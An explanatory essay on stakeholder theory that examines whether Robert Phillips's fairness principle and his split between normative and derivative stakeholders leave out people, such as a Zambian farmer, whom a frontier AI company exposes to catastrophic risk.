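# Normative and derivative stakeholders: does fairness-based stakeholder theory leave out the people AI companies put at risk?

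## Who has a stake in a company: the question before 1997

Stakeholder theory is a body of work in management and business ethics about which groups a company's managers must take into account, and why. The word "stakeholder" plays on "shareholder". Writers on the subject agree that managers answer to more people than the owners, usually including workers, customers, suppliers and lenders. They disagree about who else counts as a stakeholder and what stakeholders are owed. The business ethicist Robert Phillips proposed an answer based on fairness, first in a 1997 article and then in the book *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics* (2003). He argued that a company has special obligations to the people who voluntarily cooperate with it and whose contributions it accepts. In his account, people whom the company merely affects have no such claim, and critics have attacked him for this.

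Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are a hard case for this answer. Consider a farmer in northern Zambia who has never used an AI system, owns no shares, sells her maize locally, and has never heard of the Californian firm that is training one of the strongest models in the world. Suppose the model helps somebody build a pathogen, or the company loses control of it, and the resulting global catastrophe reaches her village. She is an involuntary risk bearer, a person whom a company's activity exposes to serious harm without that person's agreement or participation. Does the company owe her anything as a stakeholder?

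Hardly anyone would deny that the company wrongs her if it kills her through carelessness. Writers dispute whether she also has a claim as a stakeholder, the sort of claim a worker or a customer has to fair treatment when managers decide how to run the firm. If she lacks it, a further question is whether a theory that gives it to the customer and not to her can be right.

### The early definitions

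The word "stakeholder" entered the management literature in 1963, in an internal memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute, which advised companies on planning. According to R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), the memo defined stakeholders as "those groups without whose support the organization would cease to exist". It listed shareowners, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and society. The institute's researchers wanted executives to understand what these groups needed, because a plan that lost their support would fail.

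The farmer does not meet this definition, since the AI company would survive without her support. She might count as part of "society", but Freeman doubted that "society" met the definition. He asked whether a privately owned specialty steel firm needs society's support to survive, and whether a firm with no debts needs lenders.

In Sweden, the organization theorist Eric Rhenman used the word "stakeholder" in 1968 for people who depend on the company for their personal goals and on whom the company depends. Freeman objected that the "and" could exclude groups that depend on a firm that doesn't depend on them. He noted that replacing it with "or" gives something close to his own definition, in which a stakeholder is "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" the organization's pursuit of its objectives.

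That definition includes the farmer, at least by its wording, but Freeman included affected groups to help managers anticipate trouble. He thought it was obvious why managers should watch groups that can affect the firm, but less obvious why they should watch groups that the firm affects. His explanation was that groups with no influence twenty years earlier had since gained some, largely because firms had ignored their effects on those groups. In *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, Freeman (2004) narrowed the condition, writing that managers should worry about a group if it can affect the firm, or if the firm affects it and it can "reciprocate".

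The farmer cannot affect the company in return. Freeman also wrote in 1984 that managers who put the concept to practical use must be willing to ignore groups with little or no impact on the corporation at the time. Yet he wrote that some companies must count terrorist groups among their stakeholders, however unsavory that is, because terrorists can disrupt operations. When Freeman called a stakeholder "legitimate", he meant only that spending time and money on the group makes managerial sense, whether or not its demands are appropriate. By this standard, a manager has more reason to deal with a terrorist group that can disrupt the company than with the farmer.

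Freeman deliberately set aside the moral question of whose claims on the company's resources are justified. He was writing a strategy textbook and left that question for a joint project with the sociologist William Evan.

### Moral and instrumental reasons

Freeman limited his advice by distinguishing two kinds of prescription. "If you want to manage effectively, take your stakeholders into account" applies only to people who want to manage effectively, while "You ought to communicate with critics" applies unconditionally. He said he was more certain about the relevance of the first kind.

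In 1995 Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston made a version of this distinction standard in the field. They separated three uses of stakeholder theory: descriptive, to describe what corporations are like; instrumental, to look for links between attention to stakeholders and ordinary measures of performance such as profit; and normative, to determine what managers morally ought to do. They held that the normative use underpins the other two. According to TheorizeIt's reference page *Stakeholder theory*, they saw the interests of all stakeholders as having intrinsic value, meaning that those interests count whether or not serving them improves the company's results.

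The managers of a chemical plant upstream of a village may clean its wastewater because the villagers could sue, or because poisoning people is wrong. While the villagers have lawyers, either reason is enough for them to install a filter. If the villagers lose their lawyers, the managers no longer have the instrumental reason, but the moral one is just as strong. Which reason the managers have therefore matters a great deal to people without power. The farmer in Zambia has almost no leverage over a Californian AI company, so an instrumental theory will do very little for her.

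Freeman never much liked the three-way division. He said he had thought he was doing all three at once and that any good theory should. That may be fair as a remark on writing about management, but it leaves open what a manager should do when the reasons support different choices, as they do for the farmer.

By then, Evan and Freeman had attempted a properly moral version. In 1988 they argued that managers should run the firm for the benefit of its stakeholders and have a fiduciary duty to act as their agents, with the loyalty a trustee owes. They described stakeholders as the people whom corporate actions benefit or harm, and whose rights those actions respect or violate. The farmer would also qualify under this description, but for a moral reason.

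Bruce Langtry, in *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business* (1994), compared Evan and Freeman's stakeholder theory with what he called "tinged" stockholder theories, on which managers serve the owners within moral limits. He concluded that Evan and Freeman had not adequately supported the claims that set their view apart. If an owner-centered theory with moral limits already forbids poisoning the village, a stakeholder theorist has to show what the villagers gain from being called stakeholders. Freeman later wrote that he had "gladly forsaken" the Kantian turn of his papers with Evan.

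### If everyone is a stakeholder

Phillips came to stakeholder theory as a doctoral student at the University of Virginia in the mid-1990s, looking for what he called a defensible moral foundation for it. His 1997 article, *Stakeholder Theory and A Principle of Fairness*, argued that existing work lacked a coherent justification for duties to stakeholders, a way to adjudicate between them, and a way to identify them.

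The last of these is the identification problem, which Phillips later summarized: "If everyone is a stakeholder, then the term is empty and adds no value." He had reason to think the category was becoming too broad. In 1997 he cited a 1995 paper in which Mark Starik proposed stakeholder status for non-human nature and asked whether trees should have "managerial standing". The first page of Phillips's own book includes the observation that business organizations "affect every human life", so a definition that covers anyone the organization affects seems to exclude no one.

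Business as a whole may affect everyone, but a particular bakery does not, so Freeman's definition still separates the bakery's stakeholders from other people. The complaint that the definition includes everyone is strongest for firms with global reach. These include frontier AI companies that could cause a worldwide catastrophe. Such companies make the farmer's case pressing, but they are also the ones for which "affected" includes everybody.

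Phillips wanted "stakeholder" to mark a special relationship that gives some people a claim on a particular firm that others lack. The word can't do that if it applies to everyone. "Person" applies to everyone and is still useful, but it marks what people have in common. A definition of "stakeholder" that includes everyone also wouldn't help managers decide how to use their limited money and attention.

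Phillips traced the identification problem to the lack of an account of why a company owes its stakeholders anything. Without one, theorists can only list groups and argue about who belongs on the list. Once they say what creates the duty, they can check which groups it applies to. Phillips adapted the principle of fair play from political philosophy to argue that a company owes duties to people because it has accepted benefits from their voluntary cooperation. He therefore sorted the groups around a firm into normative stakeholders, derivative stakeholders and non-stakeholders.

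### Clarkson's criterion: risk

Max Clarkson, of the University of Toronto, defined stakeholders by risk rather than cooperation in a 1994 conference paper, *A Risk Based Model of Stakeholder Theory*. He held that a stake is something a person can lose, and that without risk there is no stake. Voluntary stakeholders bear risk because they have invested something of value in the firm, such as money or their own labor and skill, while involuntary stakeholders bear risk because the firm's activities expose them to it.

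This definition is narrower than Freeman's because the power to affect a company is not enough to make someone a stakeholder. It excludes a journalist who could wreck the firm's reputation but has nothing at stake in it, and includes a family living beside the chemical plant, whether or not the family could ever cause the plant any trouble. The farmer is clearly an involuntary stakeholder in Clarkson's sense, and would be even if she had no lawyer, no vote in California and no idea that the company existed.

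Clarkson and Phillips both wanted a narrower definition of a stakeholder than Freeman's. The farmer has a stake under Clarkson's criterion, exposure to harm, but not under Phillips's, voluntary cooperation. Much of the later criticism of Phillips amounts to saying that Clarkson's criterion is better.

Clarkson's criterion has its own problems. Almost any activity puts somebody at some small risk, so the criterion needs a threshold, which the definition does not supply. For a company that could cause a global catastrophe, even a high threshold would make everyone a stakeholder, and Phillips's complaint about an empty term would apply again. A person's exposure to a risk also does not show by itself what the company must do about it. The company might owe an involuntary stakeholder the same consideration as a worker who has given it twenty years, or only what anyone owes a bystander, which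 is not to hurt her.

### Obligations and natural duties

Phillips's theory depends on a distinction from philosophy, for which he relied on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and A. John Simmons's 1979 book on political obligation.

An obligation is a moral requirement that you owe to particular people because of something you did, such as making a promise or accepting a benefit. If you promise to help a friend move house on Saturday, you owe that help to her but not to her neighbor, even if the neighbor is moving the same day. Without the promise, you would not owe it to your friend either.

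A natural duty is a moral requirement that we owe to everyone, whatever we have agreed to or accepted. A cyclist must not run down a stranger walking ahead on the path, even if the cyclist has promised the stranger nothing and taken nothing from him. Some of Rawls's natural duties also require people to act, such as the duty to help someone in need or in danger when the helper can do so without excessive risk or loss.

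An AI company could therefore have a natural duty not to injure the Zambian farmer but no obligation to her, because it never promised her anything or took anything from her. Her claim on the company would then be the same as her claim on everyone else, and would not depend on her being a stakeholder.

The objection to Phillips is a reductio, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it implies something unacceptable. For example, the view that lying is always wrong implies that you must not lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and most people would sooner give up the view than accept that. A reductio works only if the view really has the implication and the implication is unacceptable. In the farmer's case, it is easy to meet one of these conditions but hard to meet both. It is unacceptable that the company owes her nothing, but this does not follow from Phillips's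 theory if natural duties survive alongside it. The theory does seem to imply that the company owes her nothing as a stakeholder, but whether that is unacceptable depends on how much she loses by having only the claims of a stranger.

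## The duty of fair play and Phillips's use of it in 1997

A worker may have a claim on a company that the farmer lacks. The idea behind that claim comes from philosophers' attempts to explain why citizens should obey the law and support their government. The traditional explanation was consent, but most citizens have never consented, so some philosophers looked for something short of a promise that could create an obligation to particular people. They proposed the principle of fair play, under which those who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe their share of the burdens to the other participants, whose sacrifices helped produce those benefits.

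### From Hart to Rawls

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the principle in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). When people run a joint enterprise according to rules and so restrict their own liberty, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. Hart called this "mutuality of restrictions". If twenty households share a private road and take turns clearing the snow, a household that has driven on the cleared road all winter must take its turn, whether or not it ever promised to. Hart held that the obligation is to the cooperating members, even where officials enforce the rules, so the household owes its turn to the other nineteen.

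John Rawls gave a fuller version in a 1964 essay, "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play". He described a just and mutually beneficial scheme that requires each participant to sacrifice something or give up some liberty, and that works only if nearly everyone cooperates. One person could stop cooperating and still enjoy the benefits, as long as the others carried on. Rawls held that anyone who has accepted the benefits must do his part. Unlike Hart, he required the scheme to be just, and he wrote of people who accepted benefits rather than people who simply benefited.

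Rawls kept both changes in *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), where he held that all obligations arise under this principle and that natural duties do not. On his account, the rules of an institution or practice determine what a person with an obligation must do. Someone who joins a game, for instance, takes on an obligation to play by its rules.

By then Rawls had stopped using the principle to explain why ordinary citizens should obey the law. He thought it applied to people who hold public office or who have used the system to advance their aims. For everyone else he could not identify the act that created the obligation, so he relied on a natural duty to support just institutions.

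### Nozick's loudspeakers and Simmons's well

Robert Nozick rejected the principle altogether in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that some people in your neighborhood find a public address system and decide to broadcast entertainment over it. They post a list assigning each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and enjoyed it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you plainly have no obligation to give up the day, since you might prefer having no broadcasts to having them and losing a day. In another example, people throw books into strangers' houses. He concluded that neither a person nor a group can hand out benefits and then demand payment for them.

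Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, answered that Nozick had attacked a principle nobody should hold. Nozick's neighbor is a bystander around whom the scheme grew up. Simmons distinguished accepting a benefit from merely receiving one. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has received a benefit, but calling that acceptance would be an abuse of language. According to Simmons, to accept a benefit a person must either try to get it and succeed or take it "willingly and knowingly".

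The distinction is easy to apply to what Simmons called "readily available" benefits, which people can avoid without inconvenience. If Nozick's neighbors had rented a hall and put on shows there, anyone who walked in would have accepted the benefit. The broadcasts are what Simmons called "open" benefits, which people can avoid only by rearranging their lives, in this case by staying indoors with the windows shut. Simmons thought people can accept open benefits but usually don't. To accept one, in his view, they must know that it comes from a cooperative scheme, think it worth what they must contribute, and not regard it as forced on them.

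One objection is that this makes the principle superfluous. If it applies only to participants, and people become participants by agreeing to take part, then their agreement already explains their obligation. Simmons replied with a story about Jones, whose neighbors vote to dig a public well because the local water has gone bad. Jones votes against it and angrily refuses to take part. Once the well is dug, he goes there every night and takes water that nobody will miss. He never consented to the scheme, but he still seems to owe the others his share of the work, and fair play explains why.

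Simmons's distinction makes the principle more plausible but much narrower. The main benefits of government, such as defense and the rule of law, are open, and most citizens barely notice them or think they cost too much. Simmons concluded that the principle explains the political obligations of very few citizens, and probably none.

A company advertises for workers and orders parts, so it has plainly tried to get what it receives from its workers and suppliers. The difficulty that defeats the principle of fair play for most citizens therefore hardly arises in these dealings.

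### Benefits that people cannot refuse

The political theorist George Klosko thought that Simmons had conceded too much. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1987) pointed out that Nozick's examples all involve things people can easily do without. He instead imagined a small territory whose neighbors have announced that they will massacre its people. The inhabitants organize compulsory military service, but one man goes about his business instead of serving while the others keep him alive. He did not ask for their protection and cannot avoid it, but Klosko thought he was obviously a free rider with an obligation to serve.

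Klosko argued that merely receiving a benefit can create an obligation under three conditions. The benefit must be worth the burden on the people who have to provide it, with benefits and burdens counted for the community as a whole. It must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning we can assume everyone needs it for an acceptable life, as with physical security. The scheme must also share its benefits and burdens fairly. Other moral claims, such as a conscientious objection to fighting, may outweigh the obligation.

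People can say they don't want such a benefit without losing it. Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (2014), compared this with a patient who refuses a donated kidney and whose doctors sedate her and transplant it anyway. She owes the donors' scheme nothing. Her refusal would normally have stopped the transplant, so we can presume she meant it. A man who rejects national defense, however, will still receive it. Klosko asked such a person to explain how he would manage if his refusal did end the protection. A sincere pacifist might have an answer, but many people who reject the benefit to avoid contributing to it would not.

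Garrett Cullity also defended obligations arising from benefits that people have not sought, but he started by asking what is wrong with free riding when it harms no one. The main case in *Moral Free Riding* (Cullity 1995) is a passenger who rides without a ticket on a bus system that trusts people to pay. The bus would have run anyway, and nobody is worse off. Cullity argued that she gives herself objectionably preferential treatment, because she enjoys for free a service that exists only because others pay.

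Cullity concluded that the unfairness lies in depending on other people's willingness to pay while refusing to pay oneself. Taking the ride deliberately is not unfair in itself, because honest passengers do that too. The unfairness also doesn't require a plan to avoid paying, since the rider may have boarded expecting a conductor who never came. Someone who never sought the benefit can be unfair in the same way, such as a fisherman who keeps polluting a lake while all the others pay to clean it up.

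Cullity did not think this justified charging people for every service they hadn't requested. If elves repair the shoes you left outside and then charge you, you may refuse. His test was what would happen if everyone treated all demands of the same kind as binding. If we all had to pay for any unsolicited service that was worth its price, commerce would become very inefficient and almost everyone would be poorer. But if everyone who fishes in the lake had to help keep it clean, they would be better off. He also required that the scheme benefit the person on balance and that their refusal not be a legitimate moral protest.

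Cullity's bus passenger acts unfairly without harming anyone. A company could likewise treat its workers unfairly even though each of them is better off than if the company had never existed. A company can also harm people without free riding on them. If its accident poisons a stranger who never did anything for it, the company has wronged her without taking advantage of her cooperation, so a theory of what participants owe each other does not cover that wrong.

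### Phillips's principle, condition by condition

Phillips found the principle of fair play in Simmons's book. By his own account, he was stuck in the fall of 1994 because Simmons's criticism of social contract arguments had undermined the approach to business ethics that Phillips admired. The same book discussed Rawls on fair play at length, and Phillips called that discussion an "epiphany". Simmons later served on his dissertation committee.

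In *Stakeholder Theory and A Principle of Fairness*, Phillips held that persons or groups take on obligations of fairness when they voluntarily accept the benefits of a mutually beneficial cooperative scheme. The scheme must require sacrifice or contribution from its participants, and free riding must be possible. Those who accept the benefits must then cooperate "in proportion to the benefits accepted". Because the principle covers groups, a company can have these obligations. Phillips later named his version the principle of stakeholder fairness.

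The cooperation must be mutually beneficial. This leaves out anyone with whom the company is not engaged in a joint activity, such as a competitor, which is Phillips's example. Two rival airlines affect each other every day, but neither helps the other run its business, so neither owes the other fairness as a stakeholder. He noted that rivals who set up a joint venture would probably be an exception. The condition also leaves out forced labor, since the arrangement benefits only one side. Forced labor is still wrong because the enslaver violates natural duties, which apply even without a cooperative scheme.

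It is less clear how much the company itself must gain. A start-up may accept years of work from its employees and never make a profit. *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefits Proviso Mistake* (2016) defends the view that a person can have a duty of fairness to help sustain a scheme that is not a net benefit to her. If that is right, the start-up's losses don't release it from its obligations. Phillips's wording also suggests this, because he measured the obligation by the benefits accepted, and the start-up has accepted years of work.

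Participants must also make some sacrifice or contribution, which excludes windfalls. If a rival's factory burns down and a company wins its customers, the company gains, but the rival contributed nothing, so the company owes it no share of the profits.

One could argue that the farmer makes a sacrifice too. The company saves money by not removing a risk that she bears, so in a sense she subsidizes it. This is the most promising way to base a claim for her on Phillips's own wording. But the sacrifices Hart and Rawls had in mind are restraints that people accept as their part in a common scheme, and she has accepted no such restraint. Phillips took the same view in his 2003 book, where he asked whether a party had "voluntarily contributed" to the company's cooperative scheme.

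The principle of fair play applies only where free riding is possible. A company that buys a box of staples at the counter could not have had them without paying, so the principle adds nothing to the sale. But an employee who stays late to fix a fault, or who moves across the country because her manager has hinted at a long career, gives the company something it could keep without giving anything back. Much of a company's everyday business falls between these cases.

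Rawls had also limited the duty to schemes that work only if nearly everyone cooperates. Phillips left out this condition, which Simmons had argued against with the example of a neighborhood that bans evening lawn watering to keep up the water pressure. Even if half the residents could water their lawns without lowering the pressure, a resident who does so while the others hold back is acting unfairly. In a company, this means that a worker does not lose her claim to fairness just because the company could have managed without her.

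The company must have accepted the benefits voluntarily. On this point Phillips's notes refer to Simmons's criteria for acceptance, so he sided with Simmons rather than Klosko, whose work he also cited. The condition protects a company from people who do it unrequested favors and then claim to be stakeholders. For example, an enthusiast does not become a stakeholder by painting a mural of the company's logo on his own house.

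The benefits a company gets from its host town are harder to classify. It applies for permits and may negotiate a tax break, so it has sought those benefits. It also benefits from quiet streets and from schools that taught its workers to read, which are closer to Simmons's open benefits. A company that chose the town for its schools has probably accepted that benefit, but the case is weaker for a company that was there before the schools were good.

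The clearest cases of acceptance are a problem for Phillips because they usually also involve a contract. If a company has agreed to pay a worker a wage, its promise already obliges it to pay. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, offers an answer with the example of a potluck supper. A guest who eats but brings no dish does something wrong, and you can describe it as breaking an understanding she accepted by coming. But what counts as an adequate dish depends on what the others have brought, and that is a matter of fair play. Similarly, a contract may settle a worker's wage but not how the company should treat her when it has to choose between her interests and a supplier's.

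Finally, the obligation is proportional to the benefits accepted. Phillips relied on this principle to adjudicate between stakeholders. It also comes from Simmons, who had used it against Nozick. Nozick asked why the neighbor who gets least from the broadcasts should give as much time as the enthusiasts. Simmons replied that this neighbor's fair share might be an hour of broadcasting, while an enthusiast's might be a day and a half.

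### An example in numbers

Suppose a company gains 60 units of benefit from its employees' work, 30 from its suppliers, 10 from its host town and none from a bystander in another country. Its obligations of fairness to them are then in the ratio 6:3:1:0. If the managers have 50 units to spend on treating these groups better, then on a simple reading of Phillips's principle, they should spend 30 on the employees, 15 on the suppliers, 5 on the town and nothing on the bystander.

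The calculation looks more exact than it is. The table adds more invented figures for what the company has already paid each group and what each group has lost because of the company's activity.

| Group | Company's gain | Already paid | Gain not yet paid for | Group's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 60 | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Suppliers | 30 | 27 | 3 | 20 |
| Host town | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
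| Bystander | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Phillips's 1997 wording doesn't settle whether wages, invoices and taxes count toward the obligation. If they do, only the gain that the company has not yet paid for matters, so the ratio becomes 2:1:2:0 and the town now has as strong a claim as the employees. If they don't, the company owes its best-paid contributors as much as if it had paid them nothing, which can't be right.

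The company's gain may also not be the right thing to measure. Klosko suggested that one obvious way to judge whether a return is proportionate is by the sacrifices others made to provide the benefit. A town that puts up with heavy trucks all night may give up a great deal for a small saving to the company. The final column gives a ratio of 2:1:1:1, and it is the only column in which the bystander counts. Her loss is as large as the town's because the company exposes her to a serious risk. She still gets nothing under Phillips's principle, since her loss is not a contribution. Clarkson's risk criterion would make her a stakeholder because of that loss.

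Filling in the first column also requires separating what each group contributes. If the suppliers stopped delivering, the employees would have nothing to assemble and the company might lose all 100 units, but it might also lose all 100 if the employees walked out. So the 60 and the 30 depend on first choosing a way to divide a joint product, and different ways will give different figures.

It is also hard to measure unlike contributions in the same units. Klosko's example is a woman who dislikes driving and writes a poem in her neighbors' honor in return for their driving her children to school. She thinks the poem took real work, but some of the neighbors may disagree. For practical purposes, there may be no truth about who is right beyond what the people involved feel. Klosko added that people tend to overrate their own performance and judge in their own favor, which is a serious worry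 if a company's managers estimate what the company owes.

He thought members of small schemes can settle this by negotiation when they can withhold the benefit. The organizers of the potluck can tell the guest that a song is no substitute for a dish, and she can stay home. For large schemes that supply indispensable public goods, he proposed democratic procedures. Skilled employees and important suppliers are in the potluck organizers' position because they can withhold what they provide to the company, while the town mostly can't.

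In his 2003 book, Phillips wrote that the principle establishes only that obligations exist and who the parties to them are. He held that the norms of the particular organization and its stakeholders settle what each party must do, and that the proper test of a norm is discussion among all the parties to it. The arithmetic therefore doesn't have to settle what each party must do, which it could not have done. But being owed nothing under the principle seems to matter more as a result, because someone who is not a party would also have no part in the discussion.

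### Who owes whom

In most of the philosophical examples, one person takes something from a group and so owes the group. Jones owes the well's members, and the passenger owes her fellow passengers. Phillips put the company in that position. It has accepted the work of its employees and the goods of its suppliers, so it owes them. In the 1997 article and the 2003 book, the obligation falls on whoever accepts the benefit. In his dissertation, *Stakeholder Theory, Organizational Ethics and a Principle of Stakeholder Fairness* (1997), Phillips wrote that obligations arise "among the participants". This wording makes it clearer that employees accept benefits too, and that a worker who leaves her colleagues to do her share is a free rider. In all three works, everyone who owes or has a claim is inside the scheme.

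A company therefore owes no duty of fairness to a person merely because she benefits from it. Suppose an AI company's model helps researchers end an epidemic before it reaches the farmer's village. She benefits enormously, but this gives her no claim of fairness against the company, because such claims come from contributing. On Simmons's view, and presumably on Phillips's, she also owes the company nothing in return, because she did not accept the benefit.

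Klosko's extension could change that. Protection from a deadly epidemic is the sort of good he thought everyone needs, and she could not have refused it. If the scheme was worth its cost and shared its burdens fairly, she might owe something toward it. She would then owe something to a company that owed her nothing in fairness for exposing her to a catastrophe. Klosko was writing about states and public goods, not companies, and would have grounds to resist this conclusion. He limited the obligation to the community that a scheme benefits directly, and set aside "spillover" benefits such as the peace that one territory enjoys because its neighbor is well governed. The farmer's protection looks like a spillover, unless the scheme was set up to protect people like her.

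The same extension could also increase the number of people to whom the company has obligations. A company receives defense, public order and the rule of law whether or not it has accepted them in Simmons's sense. If receiving them is enough, it has obligations of fairness to the citizens who pay for them. A Californian company would then owe something to many Americans who have never dealt with it. The farmer would still not be among them, because she does not help to provide those goods.

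Changing the rule about acceptance therefore does little for her. The rule determines when someone who receives a benefit owes something in return, but the company receives no benefit from her.

### Whether the scheme must be just

Rawls held that nobody can have an obligation of fairness to an institution whose injustice exceeds tolerable limits. Phillips required only that the scheme be "mutually beneficial". His principle omits the word "just" in both the article and the dissertation, where he says he derived the principle from Rawls.

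The most likely reason is Simmons's influence. Phillips wrote in a note to the article that his first pass would rely heavily on Simmons's critique, and he cited the page where Rawls defends the justice condition. Another reason may be that the condition is hard to apply to a company. Rawls defined a just institution as one that satisfies his two principles of justice, which concern equal basic liberties and the limits of acceptable inequality. He designed them for the main institutions of a society, and Phillips argued in his 2003 book that political philosophy does not transfer directly to smaller organizations. Both explanations are inferences from what Phillips cited and wrote elsewhere.

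Simmons makes a strong case against the condition. Rawls had defended it by comparing an unjust institution to an extorted promise, which binds nobody. Simmons answered that an extorted promise fails because it is not voluntary, whereas people can voluntarily accept benefits from an unjust scheme. He then looked for better arguments for Rawls's view, such as that we can't have obligations to support immoral ends. But fair play seems to hold even among criminals, because it rests on the sacrifices members have made for each other and not on the purpose of the scheme. Cullity agreed that gangsters can free-ride on their own extortion rackets.

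One might also argue that it is wrong to demand a full contribution from people who get less than a fair share of the benefits. Simmons accepted this, but it excuses only those people from contributing fully, not the members whom the scheme treats well. He proposed instead that everyone should bear burdens in proportion to the benefits allocated to them. The people whom an unjust scheme favors then owe the most, and those who get very little owe very little, or nothing if they refuse the benefits. Phillips's proportionality clause has the same effect. If a company gains a great deal from badly paid workers, it owes them a great deal, and it can't use the injustice of its own arrangements as a reason to owe them less.

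Simmons thought that a scheme's injustice is a reason to oppose it, and that this reason grows with the injustice and may outweigh the obligations of fair play. Other writers kept a moral test in the principle itself. Cullity excused people from paying when their refusal is a legitimate moral protest, so a gangster who simply keeps the money has no excuse. Klosko held that obligations to a scheme end once it distributes burdens and benefits too unfairly.

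Neither test was designed for outsiders. Klosko's concerns how a scheme distributes benefits and burdens, and Cullity's excuses a participant who protests. Rawls's requirement could cover outsiders if a scheme that endangers strangers counts as unjust. But failing that requirement would only cancel the obligations between the company and its workers, and would not create any to the farmer.

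## Normative, derivative and non-stakeholders: the distinction of 1998 to 2003

Managers cannot deal only with the people to whom the company owes fairness, because a rival can take its customers, a newspaper can ruin its reputation and protesters can block its gates. The company has accepted no contribution from any of these groups. After his 1997 article, Phillips still had to explain why managers must often attend to them, without conceding that they have the same claim on the company as its workers. He did so in *Stakeholder Legitimacy* (2003) and in two chapters of the book he published that year.

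### Power and moral claims

Stakeholder theorists often write about "legitimate" stakeholders but mean different things by the word. Freeman called a group legitimate if managers had good reason to spend time on it, while other writers used the word for groups with a moral claim. Read in that moral sense, Freeman's definition implies that a gang gains a moral claim on a company by becoming able to wreck it. Counting only groups with moral claims avoids this result, but it gives managers a theory that leaves out their competitors.

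Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, had separated the two ideas, at least as labels. They proposed that managers give a group more attention the more it has of three attributes: power, legitimacy and urgency. They called a group "dependent" if it has an urgent, legitimate claim but no power, because it needs others to press the claim. Their example was the residents of the Alaskan coast after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill.

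Their account explains whom managers notice, while Phillips was asking whom managers ought to notice, and why. They also took their idea of legitimacy from sociology, where a party is legitimate, roughly, if people in a society generally see its conduct as proper. By that standard, people everyone despises can lack legitimacy even while a company is poisoning them.

*Stakeholder Legitimacy*, a chapter in Phillips's book with the same title as the article, attributes the problem of identifying stakeholders to a poor understanding of legitimacy. The chapter's epigraph is Clarkson's remark that nobody should use stakeholder theory to "weave a basket big enough to hold the world's misery". Clarkson's own risk criterion would count a great many people as stakeholders, but he evidently wanted a limit too.

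Phillips's solution was to divide legitimacy into two kinds. A group has normative legitimacy if the company owes it an obligation of fairness. A group has derivative legitimacy if it can help or harm the company and the people to whom the company owes fairness. Managers have a moral reason to attend to both kinds of group, but their reason to attend to derivative groups comes from what they owe to the normative ones.

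Suppose a babysitter notices a bad-tempered dog in the next garden. She is morally required to keep an eye on it because a child is in her care, but she doesn't owe this to the dog. If she ignores the dog and it bites the child, she has wronged the child and the parents. Similarly, suppose managers ignore a boycott they could have settled cheaply, and a factory closes. On Phillips's account, they have failed the factory's workers and suppliers, but ignoring the boycott was not in itself unfair to the boycotters.

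Phillips's distinction improves on Freeman's use of "stakeholder". Both Freeman's manager and Phillips's manager may spend time on a terrorist threat, but Phillips's manager can say for whose sake she does it. She also has no reason to give the terrorists what they want if she can protect her workers in another way. Attending to a derivative stakeholder may mean negotiating with it or hiring guards against it.

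The distinction between normative and derivative stakeholders doesn't depend on the principle of fairness. *Stakeholder Legitimacy* relies on that principle, but Phillips noted there that his account of legitimacy applies to any "normative core", meaning any explanation of why a company has moral obligations to its stakeholders. If the core were Clarkson's criterion of risk, people living under a factory's smoke would be normative stakeholders, while a newspaper that could damage the factory's owner would still be a derivative one. So people at risk lose their direct claim because Phillips combined the distinction with a principle about contribution, not because of the distinction itself.

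### Sorting the groups

Combined with the fairness principle, the distinction gives managers a series of questions to ask about any group:

1. Has the company voluntarily accepted benefits that the group voluntarily contributed? If so, the group is a normative stakeholder.
2. If not, can the group significantly help or harm the company and its normative stakeholders? If so, it is a derivative stakeholder.
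3. If not, does a normative stakeholder care about the group or its cause? If so, it is still a derivative stakeholder, as a stakeholder proxy.
4. If the answer to all three questions is no, the group is a non-stakeholder.

In *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory*, Phillips (2004) listed financiers, employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as the groups that typically pass the first test. He called them stakeholders "at a minimum" before discussing the disputed candidates. Local communities have the weakest claim to be on the list, since a company may never have sought much of what it gets from them.

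Competitors fail the first test, as they did in 1997, but pass the second. Managers must watch them closely, though they have no stakeholder obligation to look after competitors' well-being. The same goes for the media. A company may spend a good deal of money on its newspaper coverage, but Phillips held that it does so only for its own purposes.

His 2004 article shows how hard it is to remove the old ambiguity. He contrasts "normative or legitimate" stakeholders with derivative ones, and a few lines later he calls competitors legitimate stakeholders because they can affect the company. This fits his theory if the second "legitimate" means derivatively legitimate, but a manager reading quickly could conclude that derivative stakeholders both are and are not legitimate.

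Organizations often have more than one relationship with a company. Samsung competes with Apple in selling phones and also supplies it with screens. It is a normative stakeholder of Apple as a supplier and a derivative one as a competitor. Apple would owe Samsung fair treatment over the screens but would not have to compete less hard against it in the phone market. The procedure therefore works best if managers apply it to one relationship at a time.

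### Activists and proxies

Phillips discussed social activists at greater length than competitors or the media. He argued that they are not normative stakeholders, because the company has accepted nothing from them and they have contributed nothing to its cooperative scheme. As he put it, "The stuff of reciprocity is absent." An activist may be right about the company, and may even benefit it by exposing a dangerous product, but the company has not sought or willingly accepted that contribution.

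Activists can still become derivative stakeholders through their power. Phillips discussed the case of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. In September 1989 some of its members chained themselves to a balcony in the New York Stock Exchange to protest the price of the AIDS drug AZT. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, cut the price by a fifth a few days later. A group that can influence a company in this way is a derivative stakeholder.

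Some of the people for whom ACT UP campaigned were buying AZT, so they were customers of the company and therefore normative stakeholders. Others needed the drug but could not afford it, so they had given the company nothing and would not have been normative stakeholders. Few of them could have hurt the company alone, so the procedure would have made them non-stakeholders if no one had taken up their cause.

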